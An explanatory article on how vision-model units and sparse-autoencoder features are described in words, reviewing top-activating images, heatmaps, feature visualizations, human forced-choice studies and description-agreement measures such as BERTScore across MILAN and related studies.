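# Turning visual interpretability evidence into verifiable text descriptions

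## What do the images show, and what does a description claim?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes an output, such as the name of the object shown or a list of numbers for other programs to use. Along the way, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning. Their roles result from training, and interpretability research tries to work out what they are. The most common method in vision is to collect the images that produce the highest values of one internal number and describe in a few words what they have in common, such as "dog faces". These descriptions are convenient because a person can search ten thousand phrases but not ten thousand grids of photographs. They are also easy to get wrong, because a phrase can fit every image collected and still mispredict how the model will respond to a new one.

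### Units, activations and neurons with several meanings

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word *unit* for any part of a network that gives a single number for an input. That number is the unit's *activation*, and when it is high, people say the unit fires. The simplest unit is one neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, a unit is usually a channel, the output of one filter at every position. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and computes a set of numbers for each patch. Either way, there are many values per image, and a researcher who wants only one has to take their average or maximum. An average favours images in which a pattern covers a large area, while a maximum favours images with one intense spot.

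Oikarinen and colleagues define a description as a human-readable approximation of the function that maps an image to the unit's activation. So a description has to be right about the images on which the unit stays near zero as well as those on which it fires.

Many neurons can't be described by a single phrase. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images made to excite the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property shared by cats and cars. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. The likely reason is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues traced one case through the weights. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels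 at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, so the network doesn't need a separate car neuron in that layer.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual remedy. An SAE is a small second network that takes the list of activations $z$ at one point in the vision model and rewrites it as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. In the version used in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026), the encoder computes $f(z) = \mathrm{TopK}(zW_{enc} + b_{enc})$. It multiplies $z$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry, keeps the $k$ largest results and sets the rest to zero. The decoder tries to rebuild $z$ from the remaining entries by computing $\mathrm{SAE}(z) = f(z)W_{dec}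 + b_{dec}$, and training adjusts both halves until the result is close to the original. Each entry of $f(z)$ is the activation of one *feature*, so a feature is a unit like any other, and the matching row of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the model's representation. The SAEs in that paper have 8,192 features. Because only a few can be active at once, researchers hope that each will stand for one thing, and there is evidence that this partly works. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) found SAE features significantly closer to having a single meaning than the neurons they came from.

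### Three kinds of picture

The oldest and simplest evidence is a set of *top-activating images*. Researchers run a large collection of photographs through the model, record the unit's activation on each, and keep the few with the highest activations. Ferrando's group keeps five, while *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) keeps fifteen. The results depend on what the collection contains, so a unit that responds to X-rays will seem to respond to something else if the collection is all holiday photos.

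A *heatmap* adds information about location. One way to make it is to overlay the unit's activations on the image, position by position. Applying a cutoff turns this overlay into a yes-or-no *mask*; Hernandez and colleagues mark the regions where the activation exceeds the 99th percentile of that neuron's values. The other way treats the model as a black box. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by how strongly the unit fires when that pixel is visible. The two approaches can disagree because an overlay marks where the activation is high, but that activation may depend on other parts of the image.

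The third kind, *feature visualization*, generates an image from scratch instead of using photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjust all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Without constraints, this produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing. Researchers therefore penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive, or restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. Each constraint makes the result look more natural but also brings back some of the accidental associations of natural photographs.

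A synthetic image is useful because it contains only what raised the activation, whereas a photograph also contains whatever else was in front of the camera. But one such image may show only part of what a unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit whose visualization looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimized for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, but all had a fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit fit this finding, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate it. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic worry in *Don't trust your eyes*. They altered a network so that its visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy stayed the same. They also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images along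 largely different paths from natural ones, which makes it less certain that a visualization explains how a network responds to a photograph.

Showing a viewer all three kinds together, as Colin and colleagues do, helps with some of this but not all of it. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two SAE features that fire on nearly identical images and regions. One concerns whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is, but a viewer couldn't tell which is which from the top images and heatmaps.

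### What "grass" could mean

Suppose the pictures are clear and everyone sees the same thing in them. The words can still be ambiguous. Hernandez and colleagues, whose program MILAN writes descriptions of neurons automatically, open with a neuron from a network that classifies scenes. It fires on patches of grass near animals and does not fire on grass with no animals nearby. A mask of its activations covers the grass and can leave out the animal altogether. A hurried viewer would write "grass", and might mean any of these:

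1. The unit fires on all grass.
2. The unit fires only on grass.
3. Grass causes the unit to fire.
4. The unit's output makes the model treat the image as one of grass.

Checking whether the neuron fires on all grass requires pictures chosen because they show grass, regardless of activation, such as empty lawns, golf courses and verges. The top-activating images can't serve this purpose because they were all selected for making the neuron fire. This neuron doesn't fire on all grass, but a reader couldn't learn that from fifteen pictures of grazing animals.

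Testing whether the unit fires *only* on grass requires the reverse search. This means checking the images on which it fires, including those with moderate activations, to see whether the marked region always contains grass. The top images do help here, but they are only a small part of the evidence, and a polysemantic unit's other triggers may rank lower. According to the published account, the neuron passes this test.

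The causal claim is harder to verify, because photographs of grazing animals contain grass, animals, fences and daylight together. Separating their effects requires changing one while keeping the rest the same. For this purpose, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, built two collections of synthetic image pairs in which the images of a pair differ in exactly one attribute. To test the grass neuron, one would compare an image of a sheep on grass with images of the same sheep on sand and the same grass without the sheep. If the activation drops in both altered versions, then grass activates the neuron only when an animal is present, and the description "grass" is incomplete because it omits the animal.

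No set of input images, edited or not, can establish the claim about the unit's output, because that claim concerns what happens after the unit. Testing it requires changing the activation itself, for instance by raising it while the model processes an image of a car park and checking whether the prediction shifts towards pasture. Even then, as Gu and colleagues point out, a changed category doesn't show which visual property caused the change. A shift towards "pasture" could come from added grass or added cows.

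In language models, the inputs that activate a feature can differ widely from the outputs it promotes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model's output moved towards war. The two topics are related (trade wars, bidding wars), but a description based only on the activating text would have missed the connection to war. Across several models, the descriptions they derived from a feature's effect on the output were generally better at identifying that effect, but worse at predicting which inputs would activate the feature.

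Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the separate claims, also on text. They sampled 300 descriptions that the language model GPT-4 had written for neurons of the older GPT-2 XL, all from the small fraction that GPT-4's own scoring rated best. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test strings that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". When Huang and colleagues intervened on the activations, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts through to the output. Vision neurons may well behave better, but the result is a reason not to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Huang and colleagues also note that some of the trouble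 comes from ambiguous language, since "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2003.

Olah and colleagues show that a description can be tested thoroughly. For a family of units in InceptionV1 that seem to detect curves, they collected visualizations and photographs, including photographs that activated the units only moderately. They tested drawn curves of varying orientation and bend, and found that straight lines and sharp corners did not excite the units strongly. Rotating a photograph made one unit stop firing and the next in the family start. They then worked out the curve-detecting computation from the weights, checked that later units for circles and spirals used it, and built a working imitation by setting the weights by hand. They still allow that something else may, rarely, make these units fire. Few units have been studied this closely, and most published descriptions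 are based on only a few of the images that activate a unit most.

### Plausible, agreed and wrong

Three properties of a description are easy to confuse. *Plausibility* is how well it seems to fit the images shown as evidence. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit are. *Accuracy* is how well the description predicts the unit's activation on images not used to write it.

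A toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows that people can agree on a description that predicts a unit's behavior wrongly. The unit fires on pets. Given images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires only on the first three. If three people saw just those three images and all wrote "animal", they would agree perfectly and their description would fit everything they saw. But it would wrongly predict that the unit also fires on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. If they had instead written "dog", "furry faces" and "pets", they would have agreed less, but "pets" would have been exactly right.

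The same kind of error occurs with real features. Ferrando and colleagues report a feature that an automatic labeller described, based on its top-activating images, as a bird perched on a branch amid blossoms. The label was plausible because the images did contain a bird. But when they gave the model a blank white image and artificially added the feature, the model described intertwining branches with small dark berries and did not mention a bird.

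People's confidence that they understand a feature is weak evidence that they do. Colin and colleagues had participants describe features from six vision models and rate their own confidence. They measured plausibility by comparing each description with crops from the nine images shown, and agreement by comparing descriptions with one another, so neither score involved a new image. Participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, a widely used model from Meta, but DINOv2 ranked last of the six models on agreement and second to last on plausibility.

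### Who relies on descriptions

People who audit or repair models use descriptions to find relevant units, because they can't inspect every unit by eye. Hernandez and colleagues demonstrate both uses. For the audit, they tested whether blurring the faces in a training set stops a classifier from learning about faces. They used MILAN to describe units in 12 classifiers trained on blurred photographs and in matching ones trained on the originals, searched the descriptions for words like "face", "nose" and "eyes", and looked at each match themselves. They counted 213 face units in the models trained on the originals and 142 in those trained on blurred photographs, so blurring reduced the number of face units but did not eliminate them. Several of the remaining 142 appeared to respond preferentially to the faces of women or of Asian people.

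In such an audit, the person checking will notice if MILAN wrongly describes a unit as a face unit, but the search will miss any face unit that MILAN describes as something else, so the count of 142 is better read as a minimum. MILAN does make mistakes of this sort. It described a unit as "Athletes" when a human annotator had described it as "the crowd". An overlooked unit could matter much more in medical and driving systems, which Colin and colleagues mention as growing uses of vision models.

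Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to repair a classifier. They trained it on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, then tested it on photographs with a random class name there. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. Based on the descriptions, 300 of the 1,024 units seemed to respond to text. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while deleting units chosen without the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The descriptions clearly helped, but before deleting any units, the researchers also measured how much accuracy on ordinary images depended on each text unit, so that they could delete the least important first. Deleting units based only on the label "text" would risk removing some that the classifier needs for something else.

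## How much do the images tell a viewer?

People and programs both write descriptions from the kinds of images introduced above. If the images don't make clear what a unit responds to, careful wording won't fix that. Several groups have therefore measured how much a viewer learns from the images alone.

### Picking the image that activates the unit

The usual test is a forced choice. A participant sees reference images for one unit, typically nine that activate it most on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. Two new photographs appear between them, one from each end of the unit's range, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing gives 50%, so a higher score suggests that the participant learned something about the unit from the reference images.

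In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues used this test to find out whether feature visualizations help people predict the activations of channels in InceptionV1. Top-activating photographs, included only as a baseline, helped more. The ten participants scored 92% with photographs, 82% with feature visualizations and close to 50% with no reference images. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with feature visualizations. Experts on neural networks did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had hand-picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

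Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage here because the two test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a model responds to natural images, which seems right for anyone writing descriptions. A bigger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they made the task as easy as they could by taking the test images from the extreme ends of each unit's range, so their scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

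In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the test to crowd workers to find out whether newer models have units that are easier to understand. They tested nine models, from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. Thirty people judged each of 767 units. With photographs as references, people scored roughly 80% on every model, and no model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Photographs again led to higher scores than synthetic images in every model for which the researchers could make both.

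### Right answers without understanding

A score of 80% may overstate how well people understood the units, because participants also saw the images that activate a unit least. Three participants in the 2020 study said that these images had played an important part in their decisions. Colin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial in which a glance at the low-activation images is enough to conclude that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can then rule out the test image that belongs with the corn and pick the other one, without knowing what the unit does respond to.

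To measure the effect, they repeated the test for two of the nine models, replacing the high-activation reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what activates the unit, so anyone relying on them would be guessing. They kept the low-activation images. For ResNet-50, 62 participants still scored 60.0% (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0), and for ViT-B/32, 46 participants scored 53.6% (51.3 to 55.9). Both scores are above chance, and elimination alone helped participants more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

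| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with mid-ranked images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

When Colin and colleagues subtract the second row from the first, the order of the models reverses and ViT-B/32 comes out ahead. (They report 27 points for it, though their own figures give 26.4.) The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

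However, the reversal depends on measuring gains by subtraction. A model that starts from 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one that starts from 53.6% can gain 46.4. The last row of the table divides each gain by the largest gain possible, and by that measure the two models are practically tied. The control experiment is therefore strong evidence that a three-point lead in the raw scores means nothing, but much weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is the easier model to understand.

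This criticism applies less to the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues also ran trials without any low-activation images, so people could not answer by elimination. Given a single high-activation photograph, people scored 73%, compared with about 65% for a single synthetic image. Their condition with no reference images would not have exposed the problem, because it also removed the low-activation images.

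Elimination does use real information about a unit. If corn doesn't activate the unit, a full account of the unit would have to include that. But this doesn't support a description like "dog faces", which is about what makes the unit fire.

Both of these human studies used the network's own units, mostly channels, rather than SAE features. There is less evidence about SAE features in vision. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, observe that researchers very often judge such features by technical measures like sparsity, without user studies. The newest forced-choice test, by Gu and colleagues, does use SAE features, but its viewer is OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Terra. The test is also harder, because the two images in each pair are more similar overall, as the vision model represents them, than 99% of random pairs, yet they differ sharply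 in the feature's activation. Both may show much the same kind of bird, so the viewer can't just rule out the picture with the wrong subject.

Across four datasets (two of birds, one of cars, and the general-purpose ImageNet) and two vision models, top-activating images with heatmaps gave accuracies between 61% and 75%. Adding low-activation images raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points in all eight combinations of dataset and model. In this design the gain more likely comes from contrast. A bird that resembles the others but does not activate the feature helps to show which detail matters. Nobody has run the mid-ranked control on this test, however, so 50% may not be the right floor. The viewer also did worse in all eight combinations when it received a sentence that the same model had written from the top images instead of the images themselves, because the sentence left out some of what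 the images convey.

### What top-activating images leave out

The human scores of about 80% came from test images at the extremes of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two models with test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations, keeping the reference images at the extremes. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, so a description that fails there fails on most of the images it should cover. Units that people understood well with the most extreme test images did not reliably stay easy with less extreme ones.

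The harder test may have been unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and to another at lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this and found that activations form a single hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. They take this to mean that the unit behaves the same way throughout. That doesn't quite follow, since the different triggers of a polysemantic unit could produce overlapping ranges of activation. But if the unit does respond to different things at different levels, a description written from the top images would still be incomplete, because those images would show only one of its several triggers.

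At least one paper has shown that the middle of the activation range can contain important information. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examines a model with a known bias that was visible in images with middling activations but not in the top-activating images.

Top-activating images also contain too many things at once, as those of the grass neuron did. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects feathers, whose top images will mostly be of birds. The choice of dataset also affects how people interpret a unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a case from the language model BERT in which annotators assigned very different meanings to the same direction in the model's activations, depending on which dataset supplied the top examples. A viewer who sees examples from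 only one dataset can't tell that another might suggest a different meaning.

### Why synthetic images don't solve the problem

The forced-choice results suggest that viewers learn less from feature visualizations than from photographs, even though feature visualization was meant to distinguish features that appear together in photographs, such as feathers and birds. *Don't trust your eyes* offers some reasons for this.

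Geirhos and colleagues built the altered network that displayed the Mona Lisa by adding a small classifier and a switch. The classifier distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The switch then passes on, for example, the signal of a feather unit for photographs and that of a donut unit for synthetic images. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. When the researchers did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy dropped only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

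This manipulation requires access to the model, and Geirhos and colleagues present it mainly as a proof of concept. It matters most for outside audits, where a company might want to hide something. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues later showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) that an attacker can get a similar result without changing the network's architecture. They also proposed a defense.

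In *Don't trust your eyes*, the evidence that synthetic images take a different path through ordinary networks than photographs do comes from the last layer of InceptionV1. Each unit there stands for a known class, so the visualization of the "cat" unit can be compared with cat photographs by how they activate earlier layers. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualization's activations were about as similar to those of cat photographs as the activations of an unrelated class would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. A different path doesn't prove that the visualization misrepresents what the unit detects.

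Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation on image $x$, and suppose that a viewer knows exactly which images produce the highest value $f_{\max}$ and the lowest value $f_{\min}$, and what those values are. Without any insight, the viewer could always guess the midpoint, and would never be off by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

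According to the theorem, no method of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. Any method will be wrong by at least that much on some other unit with the same two extreme images and values. The viewer can't even be sure whether a new image falls nearer the top or the bottom of the range, because someone who knows where a function peaks still knows very little about its values elsewhere. A handful of top-activating photographs has much the same weakness.

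This is a worst-case result. Real units may behave far more predictably than the ones in the proof, and people with synthetic reference images scored well above chance on easy trials. Still, a visualization doesn't show how a unit behaves between its extremes, so anyone relying on one needs other evidence of that. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them.

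Newer methods produce clearer images. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated synthetic images for 100 SAE features without knowing which method had made them, and they rated the images from the paper's new method clearest. The raters did not have to predict any activations, so their ratings measure how plausible the images look, not how well they help a viewer predict what activates a feature.

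The clearest image also may not be the one with the highest activation. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to a model of brain responses. It optimized several images for a brain region known to respond to faces, and the image with the most recognizable face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. This is reasonable for a region whose role is already known, but for an unknown unit it would let researchers choose the image that fits their guess.

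### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

A heatmap can also mislead a viewer, even though it only points at a place. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some heatmaps would look nearly the same if the model had learned nothing. They studied maps that mark which pixels matter for a classifier's prediction. They computed the map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputed the map at each step. If the map reflects what the network learned, it should change.

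Maps based on the plain gradient (how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly) changed, as did maps from GradCAM, a coarser method that works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout, as did a hybrid of Guided Backprop and GradCAM. Their maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using any trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", so nobody could have caught the problem by looking at the maps.

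Later work has made the original result less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backprop passes when the images are built to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. It also cites a finding that Integrated Gradients, another popular method, fails when the comparison drops the plus and minus signs in the map and passes when it keeps them. However, a re-run in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomized weights, which is consistent with the original result.

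Researchers still use the weight-randomization test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It is most useful for ruling maps out. If randomizing the weights of the model under study doesn't change its maps for the images under study, those maps can't show a viewer what the model learned. A map that does change may still highlight the wrong part of the image.

The choice between reasonable heatmap methods also affects the results. Partly to avoid the elimination problem, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a task in which participants click on the spot in a new image where they expect a feature to fire. They scored the clicks against a heatmap made with RISE. When they rescored the same clicks with a second method, HSIC, all six models lost between 6 and 14 points on a 100-point scale. The larger supervised model stayed in first place, but the smaller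 one fell from second to fourth. Colin and colleagues conclude that the broad order holds, although with only six models the correlation between the two rankings (0.71) could be due to chance.

How a heatmap is drawn also matters. In a smaller trial by Gu and colleagues, with 1,000 pairs of bird images, GPT-5.6-Terra picked the right image 70.6% of the time when a colour overlay showed the activation strength in each region, and 67.0% of the time when a contour only outlined the active regions.

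## Do people agree when they name a feature?

People can pick the right photograph or click on the right spot without putting anything into words. Writing a description is harder, and people who look at the same images of the same unit often write very different descriptions. Researchers who measured agreement found it low, but some of the reasons have little to do with whether the descriptions are right.

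### Sixty thousand descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues collected MILANNOTATIONS, the dataset that accompanies *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, to train MILAN. It contains three human descriptions for each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. Four are image classifiers, with AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-152 each trained once on ImageNet (mostly photographs of objects) and once on Places365 (photographs of scenes). The other three are two versions of BigGAN, which generates images, and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels.

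The describers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They saw a unit's 15 top-activating images with the active regions highlighted, and had to summarize everything inside those regions in one sentence. According to the instructions, the regions "might all show the same thing, or they might show several different things". Workers had up to an hour but needed only about 30 seconds. They earned $0.08 per description, or roughly $9.60 an hour. To qualify, they needed at least 100 approved tasks and an acceptance rate of 95% or more. They also had to pass a short test in which they chose the best description for each of two neurons.

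For some units, the three workers wrote nearly the same thing, such as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another unit, the descriptions were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". These share few words, but they could all describe the same fan of thin lines. For a unit in ResNet-152, the descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". These workers may also have noticed the same property, since snakes are long and thin, but someone who read only "brown snakes" would not expect the unit to fire on a chain.

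### Measuring the similarity of two phrases

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues developed this measure in *BERTScore* (2019) to evaluate machine translations and image captions, because measures based on shared words handle paraphrases badly. For example, when the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars", two older measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

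BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that also reflects the words around it. All vectors have length one, so the product of two vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. Suppose that one phrase has $m$ tokens with vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the other has $n$ tokens with vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other phrase and averages the similarities, once in each direction:

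$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\,(a_i \cdot b_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\,(a_i \cdot b_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Zhang and colleagues call $R$ recall and $P$ precision, but here the terms refer to matching words, not images. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled score, $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. After rescaling, 0 means two phrases are no more alike than random sentences, and 1 means they are identical.

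The workers' agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. These are almost certainly rescaled scores, because even unrelated English sentences normally get much higher raw scores. So the descriptions of a unit resemble each other only slightly more than random sentences do. The measure may be less reliable here, because Zhang and colleagues validated it on translations and captions, whereas the workers' descriptions average 4.5 words, which gives the language model little context.

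### Matching a program better than each other

MILAN's descriptions resemble the workers' descriptions more than the workers' resemble one another. The table gives the BERTScores for the four classifiers. It also includes Network Dissection, an older program that picks a label from a fixed list.

| Network | Workers with each other | MILAN with workers | Network Dissection with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
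| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The comparison is fair in one respect, since MILAN wasn't trained on any units from the network it described. But Hernandez and colleagues don't say whether they computed the columns in the same way. With three human descriptions per unit, they could have averaged MILAN's similarity to all three or counted only the closest. Counting only the closest would give MILAN three chances to match, so it would beat the workers' average even if it were no better than a fourth worker. They also don't say whether they rescaled both sets of scores. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

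A gap could appear even if the calculations were identical. Suppose each description is a vector of length one, made up of a part $c$ that all workers share and a personal part that varies randomly between workers. When two workers are compared, the personal parts cancel out on average, so the average similarity is $r = |c|^2$. A text that contains only the shared part, scaled to length one, has an average similarity to each worker of $|c| = \sqrt{r}$, which is higher than $r$ when $r$ is between 0 and 1. If the average similarity between workers is 0.25, this text's average similarity to them is 0.50. BERTScore is more complicated than a single product, so the exact figures don't carry over, but the reason does. Replacing one of the two workers' descriptions with a typical text removes that worker's quirks, which raises the similarity.

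MILAN's descriptions look typical in this sense. They average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 distinct words in total, compared with 4,600 for the workers. Network Dissection, which can only give one-word labels, also matches the ResNet workers slightly better than those workers match each other.

A text can even match people's descriptions well without containing any information about the unit. Lily Weng Lab's *Quantitative Evaluations*, on a project page for a competing description program, reports that calling every unit "depictions" matches MILANNOTATIONS better than any real method does. The lab concludes that the dataset can't serve as ground truth for comparing methods. That seems right for comparisons based on text similarity, although the similarity measures, which give high scores to a generic word, may be as much at fault as the workers.

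The "depictions" result also makes the workers' agreement with each other harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the general style of such descriptions and not from the unit. Comparing descriptions of *different* units would show how much, but Hernandez and colleagues don't report that figure.

However, MILAN's advantage probably comes partly from capturing what is specific to each unit, not only from bland descriptions. When choosing a description, the program penalizes phrases that people would be likely to use for any unit. Without the penalty, it matched the workers less closely on all four networks (0.27 instead of 0.35 for ResNet-152 on ImageNet, for example).

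### Where a feature fires and what it is

The main study by Colin and colleagues pairs free descriptions with a task that needs no words. It uses SAE features from six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are general-purpose models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions.

The researchers selected comparable features by taking one image from each of 559 broad classes and finding the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of that image. They recruited about 440 native English speakers online and paid them about $16 an hour. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the practice trials and attention checks and finished in a normal time.

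The "where" task is the clicking task described earlier. Its score depends on how the clicked spot ranks in the new image's heatmap. Let $p$ be the percentile of the heatmap's value at the click, written as a fraction, and $p_\mu$ the percentile of its average value. Then the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

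A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the spot of highest activation scores 1. If the average lies at the 70th percentile ($p_\mu = 0.7$) and the click at the 85th, the score is 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance for every feature, but a random click scores $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.40 in this example and lower for a feature that fires in one small spot. Scores are therefore not quite comparable across features, although they were too high for guessing to explain.

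In the "what" task, participants wrote a short description of each feature they saw and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The task covered about 300 features per model, with roughly three descriptions per feature. The language model MPNet turned each description into one vector, and agreement is the average cosine similarity between the vectors for the same feature. These figures can't be compared with those for MILANNOTATIONS, which use BERTScore and so are on a different scale.

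| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where" score (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

People agreed more about the features of the two models trained on labels than about those of the four general-purpose models. Average confidence differed by only 0.3 points between the highest and lowest models, so DINOv2's combination of high confidence and low agreement shouldn't be given much weight. The result mainly suggests that confidence barely changes when agreement does.

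Agreement was higher for models with more concentrated heatmaps (a rank correlation of 0.82, $p = 0.048$). Colin and colleagues measured concentration on a scale from 0, for activation spread evenly over the image, to 1, for activation confined to a single pixel. The link is plausible because people can see which part of the image to name when the hot spot is small, but have to guess what the active regions have in common when activation is diffuse. Agreement was also higher for models that group objects into broad categories much as people do (0.85 on one dataset of human similarity judgments, 0.6 on another). With only six models, though, one unusual model could change either result. Agreement was not significantly linked to the models' performance on vision tasks, but six models are too few to rule out a link.

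The plausibility row shows the CLIP similarity between a description and crops from the images that participants had already seen, so a description that is far too broad can still score well. The row therefore does not measure accuracy. Unrelated descriptions and images score about 0.19.

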